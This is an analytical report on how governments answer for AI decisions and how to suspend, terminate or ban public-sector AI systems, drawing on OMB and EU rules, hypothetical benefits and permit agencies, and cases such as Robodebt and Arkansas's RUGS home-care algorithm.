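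If the agent could refuse permits itself, it might check the lease register, find no valid lease for unit 12 and send a refusal. The log would show that the agent consulted an approved source, applied the correct condition and stayed within its permissions. The log might not record a conflict, because the agent could have stopped at the first failed condition without opening the tax register.

The owner would then struggle to find anyone who had decided against her, because nobody had considered whether she in particular should lose her permit. The head of licensing had authorised refusals for missing leases in general. The lease office had kept an accurate record of the old lease, and an engineer had set the agent to check that office's register first.

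Under the city's table, the agent cannot refuse to renew a permit. It must compare the registers before treating a lease as missing, so it finds the conflict, extends the permit for 60 days and passes the case to an official. The official sees both records, calls the landlord and renews the permit. If he had refused, his reason would be on file, and the permit holder could have asked him why he gave more weight to an old unit number than to a current tax record.

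The log can also show what the official would miss by handling one case at a time. If it shows 300 such conflicts in a year, the heads of the two departments have to explain why their registers disagree. Without the log, the city might resolve the same conflict 300 times without noticing a pattern. The official is still needed, because a log alone would record the 300 wrongful refusals without preventing them.

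### Answering for a class of decisions

The argument for an answerable human starts from the state's duty to justify its power. That duty still applies when people control a class of decisions instead of each case. The head of licensing tested how the agent renews permits when the registers agree, so she can answer for 19,000 renewals without having seen any of them. She could not fairly be blamed for a sequence of steps that no reasonable test would have included, so the agent should have little freedom to choose its own steps where someone could lose a permit.

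When an AI system acts on its own, officials can only partly fulfil the duty to give reasons in an individual case. If a neighbour objects that the city renewed a dangerous shop's permit, an official can read the log and either stand by the renewal or reverse it. That official then answers for the decision, even if nobody did at first. This works when waiting does little harm, but it is much less useful to an owner who has to close her shop while she waits, or to someone who never complains.

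When people control a class of decisions instead of reviewing each one, they lose the chance to notice an unusual fact before a decision takes effect. Canada requires people to make the final decision at the two highest impact levels, which preserves that chance where mistakes do most harm. The UAE's red line could do the same if it covers refused work permits.

Authorisation also becomes outdated when the system changes. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan) reports that the UAE has announced a first group of 17 partners for FedAI, the platform on which federal agencies will build and run their agents. If a supplier replaces the model underneath an agent, the agent may plan steps that the person who authorised it never tested, while keeping the same permissions. That person can answer for the new version only if she tests it before use and has the power to pause it if it fails.

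## Termination as part of accountability and human control

The official who authorised a permit agent needs the power to pause it, but a pause doesn't settle whether the city should use the agent at all. Officials use "stopping" a system to mean several different things, with different effects on the people whose cases it handled.

### Five ways to stop

At the hypothetical benefits agency, an official overrides the model when she rejects one flag and continues the payment. This does not change how the model treats the next claim. The director suspends the model when she temporarily switches off its flags and sets conditions for switching them on again. The contract and the software stay in place, and payments stopped before the suspension remain stopped unless somebody reopens them.

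Termination is a decision to end the activity for good. The chief executive or a minister usually makes this decision, because it affects the budget and the contract, although a court or regulator can sometimes force it. Decommissioning is the work that follows. If an agency terminates a model but never decommissions it, old scores may still be in its files a year later, where officials can read them.

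A ban rules out a kind of use, whichever system an agency might choose, whereas an agency that terminates one system could buy a similar model the next year. The EU's AI Act bans certain forms of social scoring. In *The urban right to AI*, a doctoral thesis on how cities should govern AI, Mushkani (2026) proposes a narrower ban. A city could not use scores produced for audit and public debate to punish anyone, unless it separately authorised that use and added procedural safeguards.

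| Kind of stop | What ends | Who usually decides | What stays in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | The effect of one output | The official handling the case | The system and every other output |
| Suspension | Use of the system, for a time | The director responsible for it | The system, the contract and past decisions |
| Termination | The activity | The chief executive, a minister or a court | Data, old scores, past decisions and the agency's freedom to try again |
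| Decommissioning | The system's remaining technical and administrative presence | The director, with IT, records and legal staff | The records needed to answer for the past |
| Ban | A kind of use, in every system it covers | Parliament or a city council | Other uses of the same technology |

Official texts do not always distinguish suspending an AI system from terminating it. The heading of OMB's main provision on stopping AI includes the phrase "Termination of Non-Compliant AI". But under the memorandum, agencies must plan to discontinue a poorly performing high-impact system until they have brought it into compliance, which is a suspension. They must cease using it only if they cannot properly reduce the risk. The difference matters to people outside the agency because an agency that announces it has "stopped" a system may restart it after public attention has moved on.

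### Why both preconditions need a stop

Under Bovens's definition, an actor is accountable only if it may face consequences. When a system keeps harming people, many of the usual consequences do not end the harm. An agency can keep using the same model to score the same claimants after a critical report, a fine paid from public money or a minister's resignation. Stopping the system is the strongest consequence in this setting because it ends the conduct that the forum objects to. A forum that cannot have the system stopped depends on the agency's goodwill to protect future claimants.

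*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to named decision-makers and written records. It also draws on a theory of regulation in which regulators begin with conversation and move to stronger measures if it fails. A warning has little force if its recipient knows that no order will follow.

The paper uses Credit Suisse as a cautionary example. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over the bank, used many of them and voiced concerns for years. It never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. The case shows that holding a power is not enough, although it can't show that an earlier stop would have saved the bank. The paper is aimed mainly at companies that build advanced AI. Three of its four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in its conclusions.

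The argument from consequences does not require every forum to have the power to switch off a model. A tribunal that hears one claimant's appeal has seen only one file, which is poor evidence for switching off a model that scores 100,000 claims. Bovens allows the consequence to come from someone other than the forum, so the forum's findings need only reach a person who must act on them. The invented agency's accountability table nearly meets this condition. If the model fails its standard, the auditor publishes the failure and the director must "correct or suspend" the model. But a director who dislikes suspensions could keep announcing corrections instead.

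The second argument concerns control. An official who can reject any flag controls individual cases, but not the decision to use the system. The agency gives up control of that decision if nobody there can reverse it, because the supplier runs the system or the staff who used to do the work have left. Rosenbacke and colleagues believe that organisations mostly lose control this way, through a series of delegations that leave nobody able to refuse. By their definition, identifiable people have control if they can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and interrupt the action in time to change the outcome. They must also answer for failing to do so when they should have.

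Timing matters in this definition because a director who can switch off a model within an hour has little control over a payment that stopped last month and led to an eviction. If a harm cannot be reversed, the power to stop has to work before the system acts. This is another reason for the city's permit agent to pass every refusal to an official.

When a law obliges an agency to use a system, parliament keeps the decision and can repeal the law. The argument requires that some answerable person or body can end the use, not that each agency can do so alone. It does count against arrangements in which the agency and parliament each believe the other decides whether to continue, while the supplier renews the licence every year.

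AI agents make such drift more likely because they keep carrying out an instruction after the person who gave it has moved to another job. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations had found unapproved agents running, while only about one in five had a process for retiring agents. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, and Rosenbacke and colleagues advise treating its figures as rough.

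### What American rules require

Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed in 2020, set out principles for AI in US federal agencies. Under the order, agencies should maintain mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI applications whose performance or results are inconsistent with their intended use or with the order. Superseding a system means replacing or bypassing it, and disengaging it means disconnecting it from the work. The provision does not specify who must use these mechanisms or how far a result may stray from the intended use.

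*AI RMF 1.0*, the risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers some of the management side of termination. It groups the work under four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. Under govern, organisations should have procedures for decommissioning and phasing out AI systems safely. Under manage, they should also assign responsibility for deactivating systems and make sure people understand it, according to Mondaq's *Implementing the NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. They should also consider workable alternatives without AI and have procedures for recovering from unforeseen risks.

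EPIC's *Framing the Risk Management Framework* summarises NIST's suggested actions, which include applying "protocols, resources, and metrics" to decisions to bypass or deactivate a system. An agency should therefore know beforehand what it will measure and who will review the result. NIST does not set a numerical threshold for these decisions. According to its explanatory text, as reproduced by myctrl.tools, performance inconsistent with the intended use does not always increase risk. That is sensible, since a model can perform better than its makers expected, but it leaves agencies to decide when unexpected performance is bad enough to stop the system. The suggestions are voluntary, and NIST is revising the framework.

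OMB's 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, has more force within government. For high-impact AI, an agency must follow seven minimum practices:

- test the system before deployment, in ways that reflect expected real-world outcomes
- complete an impact assessment and keep it up to date
- monitor the system for poor performance and harm
- train and assess the people who operate it
- ensure suitable human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm
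- give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate

If a use does not comply with these practices, the agency must "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". This requirement applies to the AI and not necessarily to the whole service around it, so the benefits agency could switch off its scores and still pay claims.

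The memorandum's clearest ground for discontinuing a system is that a required practice is missing. An auditor can check fairly easily whether an impact assessment exists, for example. The other ground, that the system no longer performs "at an appropriate level", is harder to judge because OMB does not define that level. An agency with complete paperwork could therefore argue for a long time that it need not stop using a harmful model.

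The impact assessment could make it easier to stop using the AI. It must compare the AI's expected benefit with the agency's existing processes and cover the effects of both using and not using it, so an agency that takes the comparison seriously will already have worked out what happens to claimants without the model. A reviewer inside the agency who took no part in development must examine the assessment, and any comments go to the person who accepts the risk.

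A waiver is a decision not to stop, and OMB makes the agency's chief AI officer responsible for it. The officer cannot delegate the decision, must reassess it if conditions change significantly and may revoke the waiver at any time. The agency must report each grant or revocation to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary with its justification. These are strong accountability requirements, but the waiver for critical operations is a weakness. The more an agency depends on a system, the more easily its chief AI officer can argue for this waiver, so dismissing caseworkers in effect strengthens the agency's grounds for one.

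OMB also states that the memorandum creates no rights for the public. A claimant who discovers that a model lacks an impact assessment therefore cannot rely on the memorandum to get a court to order the model switched off. She depends on OMB, an inspector general or Congress to act.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act treats the ability to stop a high-risk system separately from the duty to stop it. Under Article 14(4)(e), the people who oversee a system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

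A safe state is easier to identify for a machine than for a benefits system. A robot arm is usually safe when it stops moving. If software that approves rent payments halts, 100,000 people may go without rent money. For the invented agency, a safe halt would mean that existing payments continue and none is stopped until an official has decided the case. An engineer can't make this choice alone, because it commits the agency to paying some wrong claims during the halt.

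Article 26(5) requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to monitor it. If the organisation has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used according to the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the supplier or distributor and the responsible authority without undue delay. If it identifies a serious incident, it must report that immediately.

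This trigger depends more on harm and less on paperwork than the one in the American memorandum. The agency needs only a reason to suspect a risk, not proof, and following the manual is no defence. But the article doesn't specify what evidence creates such a reason, how long the suspension lasts or what the agency must show before restarting. The agency also makes the first judgement itself, though an authority may later disagree. These duties do not yet apply, so nobody yet knows how readily agencies will suspect that their own systems pose a risk.

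### Expiry dates and exit terms

Rules like these require somebody to notice a problem and act. A sunset clause gives the agency an occasion to decide whether to keep a system even if nobody has complained. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, suggested such clauses for public systems that make decisions about people. The agency would evaluate the system after, say, three years, and should consider abolishing it if the results were disappointing or the risks too great.

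This is a mild version, because an agency can consider abolition and still keep the system. In a stricter version, the authorisation lapses on a fixed date unless someone renews it. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose this for AI agents. Each would have a named owner, a one-line purpose written by that owner, only the permissions that purpose needs, and an expiry date. Supporters of the system would then have to explain why it should continue, rather than critics having to prove that it should end.

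Renewal can become a formality too, since an official who renews 60 agents every December may read none of the files. A lapse can also hurt people if the agency has not prepared for it. Pensions, for example, must still be paid after the agent that handles them expires. Expiry dates work better when renewal requires a short evaluation and a decision by a different person, and when the agency has tested a fallback.

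Contracts determine whether the agency can use its power to stop at a bearable cost. Mushkani proposes that cities write the following terms into contracts for AI that affects public space:

- a schedule for authorising the system afresh, with prices for updates, audits and retraining
- the conditions under which the city may pause the system or roll it back
- the conditions for decommissioning it and retiring its data
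- a named office that may pause use, require corrections or terminate the arrangement

Rolling back means returning to an earlier version. It is useful when an update causes a fault, because the service can continue while the supplier finds it. It doesn't help if the fault was there from the start, as it would be if the benefits model had been trained on biased checks.

Mushkani also lists events that should trigger a pause, such as use beyond the approved scope, clusters of complaints that indicate systematic harm, or a change in the data. Missing or outdated documents would also trigger a contractual response, so a supplier could not avoid scrutiny by failing to keep records. Affected residents could request a review and seek a suspension. These terms are proposals developed with Montréal in mind, and the thesis does not test what suppliers would charge for them. A supplier that might lose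 its income at short notice will probably ask for a higher price, which an agency should treat as part of the system's cost.

### A stopping rule for the benefits agency

A usable rule specifies what triggers a stop, what evidence counts, who decides, how the service continues and what must happen before a restart. The invented agency could write one as follows.

| Part of the rule | What the agency commits to |
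|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 30% of the claims it stops prove correct |
| Evidence | Every three months, the national auditor re-examines 100 stopped claims chosen at random |
| Decision-maker | The director of fraud and error suspends the model within two working days, or a named deputy does if she is away |
| Fallback | Payments continue, officials check randomly chosen files, and the agency restores recently stopped payments while it re-examines them |
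| Restart test | The director has dealt with the cause, and officials clear at least 85 of 100 old false alarms hidden among normal files |

Assume again that reviewers confirm all 1,000 real errors among the flagged claims. With an hour per file, they also wrongly stop payment on 400 correct claims, or 29% of the 1,400 they stop, and the model may stay in use. With ten minutes per file, they wrongly stop 2,800, or 74% of 3,800, and the director must suspend the model.

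The model and its flags are the same in both cases. The rule measures the combined effect of the model and the reviewers on claimants, so an agency could fail it by cutting staff without changing the software. This is an advantage, because a test of the model alone would have shown the same 20% precision before and after the cut.

The source of the evidence matters as much as the limit. If the agency counted only successful appeals, and one in ten wrongly stopped claimants won an appeal, it would record 280 mistakes among the 3,800 claims stopped under the ten-minute review, or 7%, and the rule would never be triggered. The rule needs the auditor's random sample because most people who wrongly lose money may never report it. The auditor also has to count payments "paused" during an investigation as stopped, or managers could meet the limit by relabelling stops as pauses.

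In an office that gives each file an hour, the true share of correct claims is 29%, but chance would push the number in a sample of 100 above 30 in about three of every ten quarterly samples. The agency would keep suspending a process that meets its standard. It could instead suspend only if the sample contains more than 40 correct claims. That would almost never happen with the hour-long review and almost always with the ten-minute review, where the auditor should expect about 74.

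This higher threshold protects the agency but leaves claimants somewhat less protected. An office with a true share of 35%, which breaks the rule, would have roughly a 70% chance of going a whole year without a suspension. The auditor should therefore publish any result between 31 and 40 and draw a larger sample next time. In general, as Rosenbacke and colleagues describe, a low threshold disrupts safe work and a high one lets danger through. A larger sample makes both errors less likely but does not remove the choice between them.

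If the director suspends the model for three months under the ten-minute review, about 700 people keep payments they would have lost. Reviewers have about 208 hours for the quarter, out of 833 a year. If they spend an hour on each randomly chosen file, they find about four errors, compared with the 250 they would have found with the model.

The suspension does not by itself restore payments to people who have already lost them. The agency stopped 950 payments in the previous quarter, and re-examining them at an hour each would take more time than its reviewers have in a year. It would therefore have to restore all 950 first and review them later, which means paying about 250 wrong claims for longer. An agency that limits spending on review may thus have too few reviewers to correct wrong decisions.

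The agency could restart the system without hiring anyone. If it flagged only the 833 highest-scoring claims and officials spent an hour on each file, the share of stopped claims that were actually correct would return to about 29%. The officials would still have to pass the restart test, which the auditor would run. Officials who normally clear 90% of false alarms would pass about 96% of the time, while those who clear 30% would almost never pass.

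### Who answers for the 30%

The director is accountable for applying the limit, but she should not choose it. With 1,000 real errors, a 30% limit allows about 428 people to wrongly lose their payments each year. A 20% limit would allow 250, and reviewers would have to clear nearly 94% of false alarms to meet it. A 50% limit would allow 1,000. No statistical test can determine which limit is acceptable, because that depends on how much harm to innocent claimants the public will tolerate to find errors.

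Under the agency's accountability table, the chief executive already has to explain to a parliamentary committee why the agency accepts 4,000 false alarms. They should also propose the limit and defend it to the committee before the system starts. The committee might notice that the 30% limit is just above what the agency achieves with its most careful review. That may be a reasonable standard, or somebody may have measured current practice and set the limit to fit it. The chief executive should have to explain why claimants must accept 428 wrongful stops and what it would cost to reduce that number to 250.

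Setting the limit in advance helps because people don't yet know who would be embarrassed by a breach. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to medical trials, in which researchers write down what counts as success before they see the results. They concede that a fixed rule doesn't remove discretion, since people still have to define, measure and verify the trigger. The chief executive should therefore answer for both the 30% and the decision to require 40 correct claims in the sample. If the director refuses to suspend after a breach, the agency should publish her name and reason.

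### What a stop can cost

The most immediate objection to stopping a system is that it interrupts a service. For the benefits model the interruption is mild, because the agency can pay claims without the model. An AI agent that does most of the work is harder to replace. The hypothetical city renews 20,000 permits a year, and its officials spend 500 hours on the difficult ones. If the city switched off the agent, it could extend every expiring permit for 60 days, and no shop would have to close. But about 3,300 permits would come up for renewal in that time, and at half an hour each they would take about 1,640 hours, when the officials have only about 80.

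So the city can stop the agent for two months, but probably not for a third unless it borrows staff or renews permits without checking them. This is a reason to prepare the fallback before launch, and perhaps also to build a smaller system. If a city can't cope with the loss of an agent that handles 19,000 renewals, it could introduce the agent in one district and find out how long its officials need to catch up.

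The harm that an interruption could cause can justify keeping a flawed system running, at least for a while, and OMB's waivers on safety grounds allow for this. A hospital that suspends a sepsis warning system because one document is missing might harm more patients than it protects. This argument against suspension is much weaker when people would continue to receive payments while the system is off.

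Stopping the agent becomes harder as officials lose the skills to do its work. After several years, the city may have nobody who remembers how to judge a disputed lease, and the written procedure may describe a form that no longer exists. People in the British experiment by Wuttke and colleagues understandably reacted badly to this kind of dependence. To preserve these skills, the city could have officials decide 500 routine renewals by hand each year, which would take 250 hours and increase their workload by half. The city would be paying for practice it hopes never to need, so a manager looking for savings will be tempted to cut it first.

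Using or testing the stop also shows whether it works. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop is only a claim until someone has used or tested it. They want organisations to test it under independent observation or admit that they haven't. The city could switch the agent off for a day each year while the auditor watches. However, it shouldn't treat the number of real stops as a measure of performance, because frequent stops can result from alert supervisors or careless design.

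Supplier lock-in leaves an agency with a formal right to end the contract but no practical way to do so. The supplier may hold the logs in a format that no other program reads, or own the improvements that the agency's data made possible. OMB tells agencies to retain sufficient rights to government data and any improvements to it, but only to "consider" terms that prevent lock-in. This is a weak requirement, since an agency may need those terms to fulfil its duty to discontinue a system. An agency that can't take its records with it may also be unable to explain past decisions after the contract ends, which would reduce its accountability as well as its control.

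Lock-in makes a power to stop harder to use, but it is not a reason to go without one. The agency has the best chance to make stopping easier before it signs the contract. The same preparation protects it if the supplier goes bankrupt or withdraws the product, since claimants need a working fallback whoever causes the interruption.

Politically motivated stops are harder to deal with. A minister might suspend a sound fraud model because it has started flagging companies that donate to her party, or because a newspaper has found one sympathetic victim a week before an election. A new government might terminate everything its predecessor bought. Yet elected politicians, whom the public can remove, may legitimately decide that the state should not score benefit claimants at all, even if the model is accurate.

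Separate rules can protect the agency against the first kind of stop without preventing the second. A suspension for poor performance should follow the published rule, and a minister who orders one without a breach should have to explain why in writing. A termination on political grounds should be declared as such, with a statement to parliament on what the agency will do instead and what that will cost. For AI companies, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend, and a right to a fast appeal. An agency could adopt both for suspensions outside the rule.

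They would also record decisions not to stop, because political pressure often favours keeping a system running, as when a minister has promised savings and nobody wants to report that the system is failing. Personal incentives can distort the decision too. A director who would be punished for every wrongful payment but never for wrongly stopping one will find reasons to keep the model on. If the press blames her for every claimant the model harms, she may switch it off at the first complaint. Judging her on whether she followed the evidence and answered the warnings, as well as on the outcome, gives her less reason to choose whichever decision is easiest to defend.

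## What happens when agencies stop using AI systems

Someone has to decide to stop using a system, whatever the rules say. Two studies have collected cases of such decisions and examined what led to them.

### Sixty-one cancelled systems

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) identified 61 cases in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand in which an automated decision system had been ended, paused or banned. The Data Justice Lab, a research group, did the research with support from the foundation Carnegie UK. Between February and September 2020, the researchers asked experts in different countries for examples and searched news reports and official documents. They also studied 12 cases in depth and interviewed 23 people.

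Agencies had put 31 of the systems into use before they stopped them. Nine ended after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums that came before any known use, many of them on facial recognition. Up to 18 of the "cancelled systems" may therefore never have run, although Redden and colleagues caution that some police forces may already have tried the technology.

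Most cases had more than one cause, so the numbers below add up to more than 61.

| Factor in the decision | Cases |
|---|---|
| The agency's doubts about whether the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or discrimination | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
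| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| A company's decision to withdraw the product | 3 |
| Other | 5 |

Poor performance is the most common factor. Some agencies tested their systems and acted on the results. The German state of Baden-Württemberg, for example, invited outsiders to evaluate PRECOBS, a predictive policing system, and their review informed the state's decision not to adopt it. But an agency may also find it easier to admit that a tool performed badly than that it discriminated.

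Outside pressure mattered more once a system was in use. Government reviews or legal challenges helped end 18 of the 31 systems that agencies had already started using, and 17 of the 31 had attracted critical media coverage. In many cases, hardly anyone outside the agency knew about a system until journalists reported on it.

"Legal action" includes local legislation as well as lawsuits. In nine of the 19 cases, city councils passed ordinances against facial recognition or predictive policing after years of campaigning. Most of the court challenges came from people the systems had harmed, or from groups such as unions and civil liberties organisations. So stopping a system often depended mainly on the people who had the least information about it.

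### How an algorithm gets abandoned

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) defines algorithm abandonment as a decision by those with authority over a system to stop developing, deploying or using it because of its actual or potential harms. This definition excludes systems that agencies cancel for reasons unrelated to harm, such as a budget cut, and systems that their owners fix and keep using.

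They analysed 40 campaigns against algorithms used by governments and companies, 16 of them outside the United States. Owners had abandoned 24 of the algorithms and were still using the other 16. The researchers built a timeline for each case from public sources and found six phases, which can overlap or repeat:

- discovery, when somebody notices a problem and calls for the system to end
- diagnosis, when critics gather more evidence
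- dissemination, when they make it public
- dialogue, when critics and the owner argue about what to do
- decision, when the owner or an authority chooses to end the system
- death, when its use actually ends

The last two phases roughly correspond to termination and decommissioning. Some owners abandoned an algorithm within hours of learning about the harm, while others kept theirs for years, sometimes by ignoring or discrediting their critics. Johnson and colleagues found that the outcome depended partly on whether people knew the algorithm existed, how visible the criticism was and what the law required. Awareness matters because nobody can start the first phase without knowing that the system exists.

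### What these samples leave out

Neither study can show how often agencies stop harmful systems, because nobody knows how many harmful systems there are. Both also rely on publicly documented cases. The 2025 American inventory lists 314 retired uses, about five times as many as Redden and colleagues found across all the countries they studied, and probably few of the 314 were the subject of a campaign.

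Agencies sometimes stop using AI systems because they lack staff or money, whether or not the systems work well. By May 2025 the AI team under the chief technology officer of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, had lost half its staff. The team paused or suspended support for 10 of its 11 AI uses for lack of resources, according to FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency’s ‘AI efforts will not succeed,’ GAO says* (2026). An IRS official also said that a model for choosing tax returns to audit might be shelved because there might be nobody left to do the audits.

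It is also hard to tell which pressures lead to cancellation. Critical media coverage contributed to 24 of the 61 cancellations (39%). But if journalists had also criticised 39% of the comparable systems that agencies kept, there would be no visible link between coverage and cancellation. Johnson and colleagues included 16 algorithms that survived, which helps, but they chose cases partly because enough public information existed to reconstruct them. They also suspect that some owners had unstated reasons for cancelling, such as money or pressure from shareholders.

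The samples are still good evidence of how a stop can happen. Two well-documented cases show how long it can take.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used an automated calculation, not machine learning. It compared the income that benefit recipients had declared each fortnight with yearly figures from the tax office. If the two did not match and a recipient could not document her earnings, the system spread her yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights.

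Suppose a woman earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and lived on benefits for the second half. Averaging her earnings over the year gives her an income of A$500 in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing. She then appears to have claimed too much and receives a demand for repayment.

The Royal Commission into Robodebt reported in July 2023 that government lawyers had given advice in 2014 doubting that averaging income like this was consistent with social security law. The automated scheme began in 2016 anyway. In 2017 a Senate committee recommended putting it on hold, but had no power to impose a pause.

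As Redden and colleagues recount, the scheme continued for years despite official reviews, press coverage and legal challenges. Recipients had to prove that they did not owe the money, although the burden of proof should have been on the state. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no lawful basis for a debt calculated by averaging, and stopped raising debts in this way. In May 2020 it announced it would refund people.

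The system was stopped about five years after the first warning, and the full public explanation came almost four years later. A lawyer could see the fault from a description of the method, without any statistical test. Requiring agencies to resolve doubts about legality before launch would have prevented more harm than any amount of monitoring afterwards.

Refunds also repaired only part of the damage. Redden and colleagues link bankruptcy, illness and family breakdown to wrongful debt claims in Australia and to similar claims made by an automated system in Michigan.

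### Home care in Arkansas

In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm called RUGS to decide how many hours of home care people received under Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Previously, a person had assessed how many hours each recipient should get. Many people with chronic disabilities lost so much care that their daily lives changed drastically.

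Johnson and colleagues describe one of them, who wrote to the state asking it to turn off the algorithm and return to human assessments. Nobody in the state could explain why that person's hours had fallen. Officials resisted calls to abandon RUGS, but legal advocates, journalists and the people affected kept pressing them. In 2018 a state court invalidated the algorithm because Arkansas had not given the public proper notice before adopting it. The state abandoned RUGS about three years after introducing it.

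The court did not have to decide whether the algorithm estimated people's needs accurately. This made the case easier to win, because the people affected could challenge the procedure without proving that the calculation was wrong. But this kind of ruling ends only one system, because a state that loses on these grounds can give proper notice and then adopt a similar tool.

Redress is harder here than it was in Australia, because a government can refund money but can't retroactively provide care that people missed, such as help getting out of bed in the morning.

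### A risk score retired without an explanation

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the US Department of Homeland Security, retired a predictive system called the Hurricane Score. It rated the risk, from one to five, that people living in the community during their immigration cases would disappear. ICE had used it since February 2019, and the department listed it as retired in its July 2026 AI inventory, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*.

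The department did not respond to FedScoop before publication. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the score had not helped ICE as intended. If so, agents relied on a weak tool for seven years. ICE could also have dropped the score because it was unfair, a contract ended or something else had replaced it.

ICE's reason for retiring the score matters to the people it scored. If an officer put someone under closer supervision because of a four or a five, that supervision might continue after the score is gone. Those people would have grounds to ask for a review if ICE retired the score because it was inaccurate, but ICE gave no explanation they could cite.

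### The deadline of 3 April 2026

Most of these systems ended because somebody objected. OMB's memorandum M-25-21 instead required agencies to stop using high-impact AI unless they could show that they had the required safeguards. It gave them a year to prepare. President Biden's administration had introduced similar requirements the year before the memorandum.

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The table combines the agencies' answers and inventories with Homeland Security's July update.

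| Department or agency | What it stopped | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | Paused or discontinued every use that fell short, by its own account | It lists only one high-impact use |
| Veterans Affairs | Moved four high-impact uses back to pre-deployment or retired them | It filled in all the safeguard fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses |
| NASA | Removed uses that fell short | Its one high-impact use had no completed independent review |
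| State | Retired one high-impact pilot | Two other high-impact uses had no information about appeals |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Announced no stop | Its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
| Energy | Announced no stop | It no longer classed two deployed uses as high-impact |
| Homeland Security | Retired four uses, three of them high-impact | It published its update about three months late |

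The rule had some effect. Labor and Veterans Affairs appear to have stopped or withdrawn systems because of it, without waiting for a lawsuit or a scandal. Veterans Affairs also completed its records for tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. A completed record shows only that the agency has described a safeguard, but a patient or an auditor can compare that description with what happens in practice.

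Other agencies treated the date as less final. The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, and Health and Human Services neither answered FedScoop nor posted updated inventories in time for its report. Neither did Homeland Security, which was partly shut down in April. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, later asked what had been happening between April and July with Homeland Security's AI uses that had no published information about safeguards. If those uses lacked the safeguards and had no waiver, the department should have stopped them in April.

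FedScoop found few waivers. The Energy Department reported waiving the independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although it did not classify the tool as high-impact. Agencies had little need for waivers if they could remove a system from the high-impact category.

### What the tax inspector general found

The IRS shows that an AI system can miss the deadline and stay in use. The inspector general for tax administration examined five high-impact uses, all of which help the agency choose its work, and found that none had a documented impact assessment under the current rules, M-25-21. Two had no documented assessment at all, and the IRS had assessed the other three under older guidance (ExecutiveGov, 2026).

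IRS staff said that they had checked the data and found it suitable, but only one of the five uses had records of such tests. All five draw on a data warehouse whose internal web page has a warning against relying on it in place of the original systems for operational decisions. Choosing whom to audit looks like an operational decision, so the warning makes the missing test records more worrying, though it does not prove that the models chose the wrong taxpayers.

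IRS managers had not prioritized writing down standard procedures for checking data, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*. They told the inspector general that, as of July 2026, the Treasury had not given them guidance on carrying out OMB's memorandum. The IRS says it introduced standard data checks that month.

The inspector general recommended that the IRS complete proper assessments and standardise its data checks, but did not recommend switching the models off in the meantime. The IRS gave itself until November to fix systems that, unless it had waivers, OMB required it to fix or stop by April.

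There is a practical case for that leniency, because the IRS has to choose returns to audit somehow and its older methods might be worse. But waivers exist for this situation, and a named official has to defend a waiver, while no one has to defend a missed deadline.

Taxpayers would have had trouble discovering any of this themselves. Of the IRS's 126 active AI uses in June 2025, 65 were too sensitive to report publicly or exempt as research, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by GAO, Congress's audit office. The high-impact IRS use described in FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows*, which was based on the public inventory, was not yet in operation. An inspector general with access to internal files could find information that was missing from the public inventory.

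### When a new label replaces a stop

An agency can also comply with M-25-21 by deciding that a system is not high-impact. The system keeps handling people's cases, but the agency no longer has to offer them the human review and appeals that the high-impact label would require.

Some relabelling is reasonable. The Energy Department removed the high-impact label from two versions of Microsoft's Copilot at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the label may never have been appropriate for a general office assistant. Homeland Security downgraded a database that immigration officers use to screen visa applications, explaining that it works as an advanced search tool and that its output is not a principal basis for any decision. That explanation is open to challenge because the tool uses facial recognition to detect fraud, but the department did give a reason that critics can assess.

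The department gave no reason for downgrading a mobile identity tool for travellers, and it deleted the information it had previously published about safeguards. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that this might be the most troubling entry, because Customs and Border Protection had done the work and then removed the evidence.

ICE reclassified a licence plate reader from operational back to pilot and deleted its safeguard fields, which had all been marked "in-progress". The exemption for pilots covers only small, time-limited ones, and the tool had been in operation since September 2025. The new label may be accurate if ICE greatly reduced its use of the tool in 2026, but not if officers kept scanning as many plates as before.

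Homeland Security also raised one system, the Transportation Security Administration's "Answer Engine", to high-impact and described its safeguards. Reclassification can therefore correct mistakes in both directions. However, the department said an appeals process was "not applicable" to a screening tool that Bowman thinks could stop somebody from travelling.

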